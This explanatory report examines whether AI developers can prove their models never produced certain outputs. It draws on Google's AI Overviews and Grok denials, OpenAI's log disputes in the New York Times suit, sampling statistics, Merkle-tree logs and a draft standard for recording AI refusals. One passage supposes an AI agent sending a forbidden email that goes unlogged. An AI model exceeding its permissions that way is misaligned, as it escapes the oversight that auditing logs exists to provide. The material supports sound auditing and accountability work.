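# What a developer can and cannot prove about what its model never produced

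## What it means to say a model never produced something

A non-generation claim is a statement that an AI model did not produce a given output, or any output of a given kind. Developers make such claims about illegal images, copied articles and dangerous instructions, usually after someone has alleged the opposite. These claims are hard to check because, unlike a test score, they also cover runs of the model that nobody set up as a test or recorded.

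In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, answers that a language model composes from web results, to everyone in the United States. Screenshots of bad answers spread quickly, including one, described by Quartz, that suggested a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Liz Reid, a Google vice president, responded on the company's blog. She admitted that some of the odd answers were real, including one about how many rocks a person should eat, but said that many other screenshots were fake. She wrote of the screenshots about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression, "Those AI Overviews never appeared." She included no logs in the post and encouraged doubters to run the searches themselves.

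In January 2026, after weeks of reports that Grok, the chatbot and image generator of Elon Musk's company xAI, was making sexualized pictures of women and children, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." This is much weaker than Google's similar-sounding sentence because it concerns only what Musk knew. It would have been true even if Grok had made a thousand such images without his knowledge. TechRadar's *‘It will refuse to produce anything illegal’* printed the post in full, but its summary said Musk "insists it never created certain kinds of images", a stronger claim than the one he made.

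People and companies that issue denials like these usually address the public first. The public has no power to demand evidence, but other audiences do. California's attorney general opened an inquiry into Grok on the day of Musk's post, as *California AG to probe Musk's Grok for nonconsensual deepfakes* (Smalley) reported. Customers ask too, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds claims about AI systems in procurement answers, system documentation and incident reports. What a company tells its customers can also end up before a judge. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued Grok's operators for allegedly misleading consumers about its safeguards, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). A firm that builds a product on another company's model may also have to answer for that model's outputs, even though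 it has never held the model.

### How a model produces an output

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The input, or prompt, may be a question, an instruction or a photograph to alter. The International AI Safety Report's glossary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system, which is the model plus the chat interface, filters and other software around it. Programmers often reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send prompts to the provider's computers and receive outputs.

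Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text before the next step. Under greedy decoding the software always picks the most probable token. Under random sampling it picks one at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. The random choices come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who kept the seed, prompt, weights and settings could in principle repeat the same choices. A generation event is one run from prompt to finished output, whether or not anyone recorded it.

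Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write the chance that a prompt *p* yields a particular text of *n* tokens as a product of the chances at each step:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of producing an exact passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the example of 50 tokens that each have a probability of 0.9. The chance of producing the exact passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the model would produce something else about 199 times out of 200 even though it gives every token a high probability.

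That is one reason Google's advice to repeat the search was a weak test. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which greedy decoding does not produce the target text but random sampling produces it in 16.2% of attempts, so most people who tried once would not see it. AI Overviews also vary in practice. Slashdot's summary of a later *Guardian* investigation reports that a cancer charity got different answers when it repeated the exact same search. Google also wrote in the same post that it had already made more than a dozen technical changes, so a reader who searched after reading it was testing a different system from the one in the screenshots.

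### Four parts, each of which must hold

Google's search engine receives billions of queries a day. The claim "Those AI Overviews never appeared" covers every query that drew an overview, so establishing it from records requires complete records, meaning records that cover every generation event. Records can be incomplete for ordinary reasons. For example, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hosts other companies' models on a service called Bedrock. AWS's customer documentation page *Data retention* describes a mode in which AWS neither writes requests or responses to durable storage nor shares them with the model's developer. Anthropic, whose Claude models run on Bedrock, could search all its own logs and learn nothing about runs in that mode.

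The records must also match what the model generated. A provider might store an answer after a filter has edited it, or store only the part that the user saw. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for checking the outputs of commercial APIs, treats that reasoning as secret and gives the customer the visible response and a count of the hidden tokens. A log of visible responses therefore omits some of the text that the model generated. Asking the model what it produced can't replace a log either. When Grok appeared to apologize for an illegal image, it was producing text that a user had requested, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) noted.

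Someone then has to choose a matching rule, the test for what counts as the thing denied. It may be a text comparison, a classifier (a program that sorts images or texts into categories) or a human reviewer with a written policy. In Musk's denial, the rule was set by the word "naked". California's attorney general had alleged that users were altering pictures of children to show them in minimal clothing and sexual situations, and Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes* (2026) pointed out that Musk's sentence did not directly answer that. Even if a search of every image Grok ever made found no naked child, the allegation could still be true. With text, the problem is usually small differences from the original, so *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) measures copying with a score that counts near-verbatim passages.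 A rule that required a perfect copy of the whole book would find nothing.

The last part to define is "the model". Developers replace versions, often under an unchanged product name. They run several copies, license copies to hosts such as Amazon, and sometimes publish the weights so that anyone can run or alter them. A denial that is true of this month's version on the developer's own servers may be false of last month's, or of a copy elsewhere. If a model generates a forbidden image and a filter deletes it before the user sees it, the model produced the image but the system did not deliver it. Google's phrase "never appeared" refers to what the system delivered.

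A non-generation claim needs all four parts, and strength in one cannot make up for a gap in another. For example, even perfect records cannot support the claim if the matching rule is designed to detect the wrong thing.

### Record claims, history claims and capability claims

If Google had searched its stored overviews for May 2024 and reported that none matched the Golden Gate Bridge screenshot, it would have made a record claim, which covers only a stated set of records. Google instead published a history claim, which covers every generation event in a period, recorded or not. Musk made a capability claim, which covers all possible inputs, when he posted that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal". In the next sentence he partly withdrew it, allowing that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes do something unexpected.

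The three claims differ in strength. If a model cannot produce an image, it never has, and if it never has, no accurate record will show one. Neither inference holds in reverse. A developer that searches its logs and then announces that the model "never" did something is inferring a history claim from a record claim, and that inference is only as strong as the evidence that the logs are complete.

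A claim about capability is also difficult to make because "cannot" is almost never literally true of a model that samples at random. If the model draws from its whole vocabulary, practically every text has a probability above zero. Cooper and colleagues set thresholds as low as 10⁻²⁷ when testing whether Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorized 50-token passages from books. A service that made a billion attempts a day at a passage with that probability would wait more than two quadrillion years, on average, to see it once. A useful capability claim therefore has to name a probability below which the possibility no longer matters.

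A claim that a model cannot output a text also has to address prompts that contain the text. Cooper and colleagues gave an open model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, 3,000 passages from its training text and 3,000 from outside it, with an instruction to repeat each one. The model reproduced both groups at equal rates because it was only copying from the prompt. A newspaper's lawyer could similarly get almost any capable model to print an article by pasting it in. The claim "The model cannot output this article" is therefore false if it covers all inputs, but this is irrelevant to the dispute, which is about prompts that do not contain the article. A developer making the claim should state that restriction.

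### Why one counterexample is enough

A history claim covers every event in a period, so a single genuine exception refutes it. But Zhao proves, with an argument about two possible worlds, that a clean record cannot establish such a claim.

In one scenario, an AI agent sends two permitted emails and its operator logs both. In another, the agent also sends a forbidden third email, which the operator leaves out of the log. An auditor who has only the log sees identical entries in both scenarios and has to return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the forbidden email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so "undecidable" is the only sound answer. The same is true of a log with two billion clean entries, provided that the audited party could have omitted one more. Zhao is writing about the actions of AI agents, but the proof also applies to model outputs.

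Zhao's solution is a record that the audited party does not write and in which any offending event would have to appear. For email, this can be the log of a mail gateway run by another team. Model outputs are harder to record this way because a model can generate an image on a machine that sends it nowhere, whereas an email has to pass through a server.

A clean random sample can support the claim that an output is rare, but not that the model never produced it. If an outsider draws a million generation events at random from all that occurred, and an accurate matching rule flags none, the standard statistical bound puts the true rate below about three in a million, at 95% confidence. At a billion events a day, that would still allow up to about three thousand a day. Google's post similarly reports policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that drew an overview.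 That ceiling would allow up to about 140 violations per billion such queries, and it counts distinct queries, although one query can draw many different answers.

An output refutes the claim that a model never produced something only if the output is genuine, which can be hard to show. Anyone can forge a screenshot, and a real one can mislead by leaving things out. When the *Guardian* later published examples of bad health advice in AI Overviews, Google answered that many were "incomplete screenshots", as Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* reported. An accuser must therefore also show that the output came from the model. Sometimes the company's own allegations make this unnecessary. *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026) reports that xAI sued a user in July 2026 for allegedly making such material with Grok. A developer that makes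 that allegation can hardly maintain that its model never produced any.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most technical proposals for checking claims that a model never produced something rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a different hash. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash.

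To create a digital signature, the signer computes it from a file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody holding the secret key signed exactly this file, though the file's contents may still be false.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data, so that nobody can later change the data unnoticed. A developer could publish the hash of today's log and keep the log itself private. An auditor who gets access a year later can hash the log again and compare the two values. But a bare hash leaks information when the hidden data is easy to guess, because an outsider can hash likely candidates until one matches. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signed statements about API requests, has this problem with short, predictable requests and addresses it by having the customer add a nonce, a random number, before hashing.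 A structure called a Merkle tree lets a single commitment cover millions of log entries.

All of these tools protect only the entries that somebody recorded. If a developer's software never logged an image, the hashes still match and the signatures still verify. Auditors distinguish integrity, which means that nobody has altered the entries, from completeness, which means that no entries are missing. Zhao proves that signatures and hash chains over a party's own entries cannot establish completeness if that party could have left an event out, even when an outsider holds checkpoints.

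## What a provider's own logs can show

A developer denying an accusation usually starts with its own logs, the stored prompts and outputs of past requests. If a search of the logs finds nothing, the developer can make a record claim. Whether it can claim anything broader depends on how complete and searchable the logs are.

The fullest public evidence on both points comes from a copyright suit. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduces its articles for users. Other publishers brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan took up the cases together. The parties have spent much of the time since arguing about logs.

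### What OpenAI keeps

OpenAI (2025) described its retention rules in a June 2025 court filing. It stored ordinary conversations on the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT unless the user chose otherwise. It purged deleted chats and "Temporary Chats", which disappear once closed, within 30 days. It kept API requests and outputs for 30 days, and business customers could ask for "zero data retention". According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), the name under which the Times and the other publishers file jointly, OpenAI told them that it does not possess or control the logs for the enterprise version of ChatGPT, which leaves another gap in its records.

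Under these rules, a search of everything OpenAI holds would cover years of consumer chats but only about a month of API traffic, so it would miss most of what other companies' products had ever generated with OpenAI's models. Amazon's no-storage mode on Bedrock creates a similar gap for the models Bedrock hosts.

Some outputs may never enter a customer log. OpenAI built a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, and a log written after such a filter runs would omit the blocked passages. A developer's staff also run models for tests and research, and those outputs might not be recorded in the customer log.

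Even the chats that OpenAI keeps are hard to search. The News Plaintiffs describe "30-day tables" in which new outputs stay searchable until OpenAI deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. In December, OpenAI (2025) told the court that only a little metadata, such as a chat's date, remains searchable after compression. To find every chat that mentions the New York Times, OpenAI would have to decompress and process billions of chats. The two sides therefore agreed to test the publishers' claims about outputs on a sample.

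### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024, reminding it to preserve its models' outputs. A year later the publishers asked for a court order. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...".

The publishers theorized that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are more likely than others to delete the chat afterwards. OpenAI objected that the publishers had offered no evidence, that they had conceded how hard it is to get their articles out of ChatGPT, and that the order forced it to break its promises to hundreds of millions of users. Wang pointed out in an order of May 16, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), that OpenAI was assuming the chats it deleted did not differ materially from the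 chats it kept. If so, losing them would not affect a representative sample, but no sample of the surviving chats could show that the assumption was wrong.

OpenAI has since written in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it fought the demand and restored users' control over their private chats.

Meanwhile the parties negotiated the sample size. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion chats and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, but the parties settled on 20 million. In August 2025 the publishers sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million chats they had picked from a metadata list. OpenAI began to de-identify the chats by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

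OpenAI then wanted to hand over only the chats that a search had linked to the publishers' work, but the publishers wanted all the chats in the sample. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all of them, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on January 5, 2026. By then OpenAI had produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per chat, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a cleaner version on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering facts.

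In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. The logs dated from before OpenAI introduced its filter against regurgitation (a model repeating text from its training data), so they may contain copied passages that the filter would have blocked. The publishers describe two older collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, that OpenAI had already de-identified for its own use. OpenAI had resisted handing over such data, which it called incomplete and unrepresentative. The publishers concede that these collections contain no chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question.

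### The motion for sanctions

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of this evidence. They allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer chats, deleted billions more and destroyed nearly all of its API logs. They say deletions continued after the May 2025 order and included chats in the agreed sample, so OpenAI had to replace about 5% of the chats the publishers had chosen.

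The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. Vincent Monaco, the employee who testified for OpenAI about its logs, swore in May 2025 that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of outputs for specific content and would need to build one. According to the publishers, his April 2026 testimony showed that OpenAI already had such tools and had compiled the 78 million chats by June 2023. Much of that testimony is redacted in the public version. The publishers add that soon after the suit began, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples of copying that the Times had attached to its complaint. If so, OpenAI could search at least some of its logs to check an accusation.

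The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats for any purpose. They also want the court to tell the jury about the deletions, and to treat as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have contained it if OpenAI had produced them properly.

Responding in August, OpenAI called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and pointed to the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also argued that the publishers had based the motion on routine practices in heavily litigated cases and on a mischaracterization of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). On the search tools, OpenAI had earlier told the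 court that its internal analysis was meant to answer a different but closely related question from the publishers'.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion. OpenAI's page about the suit lists events up to October 30, 2026, and no sanctions decision is among them. The requests for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide central issues without a trial, were also still pending on November 2, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). PPC Land reports that the publishers have held back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs against OpenAI until the sanctions question is settled, and for now press those claims only against Microsoft.

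### Twenty-four copies in 20 million chats

OpenAI relied on the disputed sample in its request for summary judgment, filed on September 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that its expert searched the 20 million chats for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, a rate of 0.00012%. It adds that the publishers' experts found rates from 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002% for The Intercept.

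These rates cannot all refer to the same thing. The Intercept's figure, applied to 20 million chats, comes to 0.4 of a chat, so the expert behind it must have divided by a larger number, perhaps a bigger set of chats or a count of individual outputs, since one chat can contain many. PPC Land reports another total from OpenAI's filing, 68 alleged regurgitations among 108 million chats, about half the rate that OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million. The 108 million seem to be the sample plus the 88 million older logs, and one would expect chats from before the filter to contain more copying. But the experts ran different analyses, so little can be concluded from comparing their rates.

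OpenAI is not claiming that ChatGPT never reproduced an article. Twenty-four genuine instances would refute that claim, and the company's argument is that copying is too rare to matter under copyright law. For that purpose a rate may be the right measure. It looks different as a count. OpenAI has said that it keeps tens of billions of chats. If there are 40 billion, and the 20 million are a random sample of them, the estimate is

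24 / 20,000,000 × 40,000,000,000 = 48,000

chats with a verbatim copy. The 24 could be a little high or low by luck, and the standard 95% range for such a count, about 15 to 36, puts the total between roughly 31,000 and 71,000.

Suppose instead that the expert had found nothing. If a fraction *p* of all chats contain a copy, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chats are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

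(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 million chats with no copies, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.15 copies per million chats, or about 6,000 in 40 billion. So even if a search of the largest sample the publishers could get had found no copies, there could still have been thousands.

Larger samples lower the bound, but slowly. The 120 million chats that the publishers asked for would have lowered it to about 1,000, and the 1.4 billion they first requested would have lowered it to about 86. Ruling out even a single copy by random sampling is nearly impossible. If exactly one of 40 billion chats contains the forbidden text, a sample of 20 million has a 1 in 2,000 chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, an auditor would need to search 38 billion chats, which is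 95% of the total.

OpenAI's expert also prompted the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 44 per million, some 37 times the rate he found in real chats. Even that limit is too low, because the outputs came in clusters of nearly a hundred per article and so were not independent draws. The test therefore gives a much weaker bound on how often copying occurs than the result from real chats, which included 24 hits, although its prompts were aimed at the articles in dispute and most users' chats are not.

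### What the search can miss

All of these figures assume that the matching rule catches every copy. If it catches only a share *s*, a sample with no hits gives a bound of 3/(*s* × *n*), and an estimate based on actual hits grows by the same factor:

| Share of copies the rule catches | Upper bound after 0 hits in 20 million | Estimate after 24 hits in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,000 | 48,000 |
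| 90% | 6,700 | 53,000 |
| 50% | 12,000 | 96,000 |
| 10% | 60,000 | 480,000 |

(Both columns are copies per 40 billion chats, for a random sample.)

A rule that catches half of all copies only doubles the bound, so a search with moderate errors is still useful. But if a rule misses every copy in a category, such as translations or close paraphrases, then *s* = 0 for that category and the search gives no bound on it, however large the sample.

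The definition of a copy can matter even more. OpenAI says the longest verbatim passages anyone identified in the chats were 29 and 43 words. If the expert had counted only passages of 50 words or more, he would have found none in the same chats, and OpenAI could have reported that the sample contained no copies. If he had counted near-copies with a few words changed, he might have found more than 24. The publishers use a looser rule for a different question, which is whether OpenAI copied an article into its datasets. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group seek judgment at this stage only where 80% of an article's three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy and the two texts also share a 16-word sequence. A copy with a few words changed would often pass that test, but a search for long exact matches would miss it.

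Redaction is meant to protect users, but it can also lower *s*. The News Plaintiffs complain that even the cleaner version of the sample still hides names and their own web addresses. News stories are full of names, and masking one in the middle of a copied paragraph splits a long match into two shorter ones, either of which may fall below the cutoff. The size of this effect is unknown until someone tests it.

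An auditor can test the rule by planting known copies among the chats, some exact and some lightly edited, running them through the same redaction, and counting how many the rule finds. If it finds all of 300 planted copies, the rule of three again gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of similar copies it misses. The result does not apply to kinds of copying that the auditor did not plant.

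False alarms are usually a smaller problem in text, because a person can read 24 hits and discard the mistakes. They matter more with images, because a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless image in a hundred would flag 200,000 in a sample of 20 million. Someone would have to check those images before the developer could report any count, including zero.

### When the missing chats are different

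The statistics also assume a random sample, and this one was not drawn at random from everything ChatGPT produced. The publishers chose the original list of chats, so they have little basis to complain that OpenAI picked it to favor itself. They object instead to the replacements, which they put at about 10% of the sample. They say that OpenAI replaced over a million chats because it had deleted the originals and another 731,402 because of a "processing error", though these add up to nearly 9%.

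Swapping 9% of a sample doesn't bias it if the reasons for the swaps are unrelated to what the chats contained. The publishers argue that the reasons were related, and that the swaps left fewer chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, some of them news articles, before it answered. The public version of their motion redacts their expert's figures on this.

Suppose that a tenth of all chats are missing, and that they contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest. The true rate would be 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 12, or about 2.3 per million, instead of the 1.2 per million that OpenAI's expert found. The estimate for 40 billion chats would rise from 48,000 to about 91,000. OpenAI could still argue that copying is rare, but it could not prove that copying never happened, because every chat containing a copy could be in the missing tenth.

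There may be some evidence on whether deleted chats differ from those that were kept. Wang ordered sampling to address the question of lost evidence, and OpenAI searched its 30-day tables for this purpose before their contents expired. The publishers discuss the result in their motion, but the public cannot read it.

The sample contains only consumer chats, and the missing API traffic is a bigger gap than the swaps. Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET and PCMag, used more than 250 million prompts to try to make the models reproduce the publishers' articles, using unreleased models and settings that only the API offers. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles and, on average, under 4.4% of the text of each. OpenAI cites these numbers to show how much effort copying takes, and they do suggest that ordinary users would rarely see it. But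 the models did produce passages from the articles, in runs that a search of consumer chats would never find.

### The privacy cost of complete logs

A provider could close most of these gaps by keeping everything, but OpenAI argued that its users should not have to give up their privacy for this. People use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and sort out their finances. De-identifying a chat removes names and numbers, but what remains may still be private even if nobody can tell who wrote it, and sometimes the user can still be identified. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had successfully fought to keep its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models out of the case.

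The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy objection "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. Wang thought the concern was sincere but that the safeguards addressed it. The parties had already cut tens of billions of chats to 20 million, OpenAI had de-identified them, and a court order restricted who could see them. Stein agreed and rejected OpenAI's comparison with a case about wiretapped phone calls. He reasoned that ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and that OpenAI keeps them in the normal course of business.

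His reasoning fits ordinary chats better than deleted ones. OpenAI tells users that it will purge the chats they delete, and an order to keep those chats overrides the choice of millions of people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. A complete archive is also a lasting risk, since anyone who breaks into it or obtains a court order for it gets everything. But a provider that deletes chats by default destroys evidence that might have cleared it or shown it was at fault, and outsiders can't tell which.

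OpenAI proposed a compromise in which it would search the chats first and disclose only the matches. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the 20 million chats would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 chats. OpenAI offered to find them using search terms and matches on short word sequences, and to describe the rest only by using classifiers to categorize what people use ChatGPT for. This would have exposed far fewer people. But an outsider who sees only the matches cannot measure what the search missed, and OpenAI, which would run the search, benefits from a low count. Having an independent expert plant test copies, run the search on OpenAI's machines and take away only the totals would remove much of that objection, though it would give one more person access to the chats.

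The publishers had asked OpenAI to search each month's outputs for their articles before deleting or compressing them, while the text was still in the searchable tables. OpenAI said it lacked the technology, which is one of the statements the publishers now call false. Searching this way could have protected users' privacy better, because a provider could keep only the matches and a count of everything it searched, and let the rest expire on schedule. The search could include deleted chats, which OpenAI holds for up to 30 days. But someone has to write the matching rule before the chats are gone. If a provider scanned for Times articles in 2025 and a novelist came forward in 2027, it could not check the 2025 outputs for the novelist's work, because it would no longer have the text.

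## Tamper-evident logs and records of refusals

The publishers suing OpenAI say that it deleted chats it should have kept and replaced others in the agreed sample. Nobody has an independent record of what the logs once contained, so the dispute depends on OpenAI's own data and testimony. A tamper-evident log would provide such a record, because anyone who had kept an earlier published value could detect a later deletion.

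The most widely used example is Certificate Transparency, a system first specified in 2013 to protect websites. A browser checks a site's identity with a certificate, a signed file from a company called a certificate authority. Authorities sometimes issue certificates to impostors. Under Certificate Transparency, they enter new certificates in public logs, where a site's real owner can spot a false one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, notes that the same method could log any kind of data.

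### A log with four entries

Suppose an image service generates a poster, a logo, a portrait and a map. It writes a record of each, E₁ to E₄, and hashes the records to get h₁ to h₄. It then hashes those values in pairs until only one is left:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final value, the root, is a commitment to all four records. The service signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes both as the log head.

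The customer who ordered the portrait can check that the log includes it. The service sends her h₄ and h₁₂, which together are called an inclusion proof. She hashes her copy of E₃ to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₃₄ with h₁₂. If the result matches the published root, the log contains E₃. She can check this without seeing the other three records. The service can't fake a proof for a record it left out, because it would have to find different data with the same hash. The proof stays short because doubling the log adds only one hash. In a log of 40 billion entries, the customer would need at most 36 hashes, a little over a kilobyte.

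A consistency proof compares two log heads. Suppose the service had published a head after adding the portrait, when the root was H(h₁₂, h₃). After adding the map, it gives an auditor h₁₂, h₃ and h₄. The auditor rebuilds the old root from h₁₂ and h₃, and the new root from all three values. If both match the published roots, the first three entries are still in place. If the service had removed the logo before publishing the new head, h₁₂ would have changed, and no set of values would produce both roots. A consistency proof for a log of 40 billion entries would need at most 37 hashes, by the limit Laurie and colleagues give.

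Both proofs concern hashes, so the service could keep h₂ and erase the record of the logo itself. A company that lets its users delete chats can therefore erase the text of a chat but keep its hash, and an auditor can count how many entries no longer have any text. If OpenAI had published log heads from the start, the parties would have had much less to dispute about how many chats were missing, though they still couldn't have learned what those chats said.

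Log heads would also make it harder for the provider to swap entries in a sample. An auditor can pick random positions in the log and demand those entries with inclusion proofs. The provider might fail to produce an entry, but it can't substitute a different chat. An auditor who receives every entry can recompute the root and confirm that the provider withheld none of them from the search. With the right matching rule, an outsider can then verify the claim that nothing in these logs matches.

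### Proving that an entry is absent

An ordinary Merkle tree keeps entries in order of arrival, so proving that an entry is absent means checking all of them. Sorting the entries by hash makes the proof much shorter. Suppose a log has four entries, with hashes beginning 1f, 4a, 9c and e2, and someone asks about an output whose hash begins with 73. The service proves that 4a is at position 2 and 9c is at position 3. Since 73 falls between those values and there is no position between 2 and 3, the output is not in the log.

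This works only if the entries are in order. If the service had put 73 after e2, the same proof would still pass, so somebody has to check the order of the whole list. A sparse Merkle tree avoids this check by reserving a position for every possible hash, which means 2²⁵⁶ positions for a 256-bit hash. The digits of the hash determine where its entry must go, and the service proves absence by proving that this position is empty. Nearly all the positions are empty, but all empty branches of the same height have the same hash, so the software doesn't need to store them.

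Neither tree preserves the order in which entries arrived, so a provider would have to keep one of them alongside its ordinary log, and an auditor would have to check that both contain the same entries.

An absence proof shows only that an output is not in the log. The model may still have produced it. If the service generated a fifth image and never logged it, the proof that the image is absent would still be valid. Because any change to an output gives a new hash, the proof would also be valid if the log contained a near-copy, such as the same article with one comma changed, or the same image cropped or saved in a smaller file. Finding near-copies requires running a matching rule on the outputs themselves, which a log that stores only hashes does not contain.

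### Transparency services

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, released a general design for logs of signed statements under a project called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks it against a stated policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof, which shows that the statement is in the log. Services must support inclusion proofs, but support for absence proofs is optional.

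Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarizing a document. A notary doesn't vouch for what a document says, and issuers can likewise register false statements. They can also register some statements and withhold others. The suggested remedy is for recipients to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust.

That remedy suits certificates because a certificate left out of the logs is nearly useless if browsers refuse those without receipts. But an image works just as well without a receipt, and someone making a fake nude of a coworker won't reject it for lacking one. The pressure that makes certificate logs fairly complete is therefore mostly absent for model outputs.

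### Four records and one rule

Tokachi Kamimura of the VeritasChain Standards Organization, a Tokyo-based group, has proposed using transparency services to record when AI systems refuse requests. The proposal is an individual draft, meaning that Kamimura submitted it to the IETF but no IETF group has adopted it. Version 04, Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, dates from October 24 and cites the Grok scandal as its motivation. It defines four records:

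| Record | What it reports | Required contents | Some optional contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | A request arrived | Hash of the prompt, type of input | Hashes of uploaded images, a pseudonym for the user, the model, the policy |
| DENY | The system refused | ID of the attempt | Risk category and score, reason |
| GENERATE | The system produced an output | ID of the attempt | Hash of the output |
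| ERROR | The system failed | ID of the attempt | Error code or message |

(Each record also has its own ID, a time and the name of the system.)

The provider must create the ATTEMPT before any safety check begins, and every registered ATTEMPT must have exactly one outcome. In the draft's example, the system receives a request with text and a picture, and one second later records a DENY for suspected non-consensual intimate imagery, with a risk score of 0.94.

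If a provider registers 1,000 attempts, an auditor should find 1,000 outcomes, for example 940 generations, 50 refusals and 10 errors. The auditor also has to check that each outcome points to a different attempt, because the totals could still match if one attempt had two outcomes and another had none. If an attempt has no outcome, either the request is still in progress or the log is incomplete.

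The rule catches a provider that registers a request and then leaves out an embarrassing result, but not one that leaves out both the request and the result. If the provider removes one attempt and its GENERATE record, the remaining 999 attempts still match the total of 939 generations, 50 refusals and 10 errors. Kamimura acknowledges that detecting such a removal requires a commitment to the whole set of registered records, such as the transparency service's log.

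That helps only once the records have reached the service. For voluntary use, the draft suggests registering them as rarely as once a day, which gives a provider up to a day to look through the results and drop whole pairs before anyone else has a commitment to them. At the strictest level, the draft recommends registering within seconds. But a provider could still run the model on a machine that registers nothing, and Kamimura states that the mechanism alone cannot detect this. The draft mentions secure hardware as a possible addition, but warns that even this does not by itself prove that the provider logged every request.

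A provider could also register a false record, writing DENY for a request that produced an image. This would still satisfy the rule, because the attempt would have one recorded outcome. According to the draft, a recorded refusal shows that someone claimed a refusal and when they claimed it, but not that the refusal was correct.

The draft forbids storing the original prompt and makes even the output's hash optional. This is partly to keep the log from becoming a collection of harmful material. As a result, even a complete and accurate set of these records could not support a claim like Musk's about naked underage images. An auditor could count the generations but could not run a classifier on them, unless the provider kept the images somewhere else and used the output hashes to show that they matched the log.

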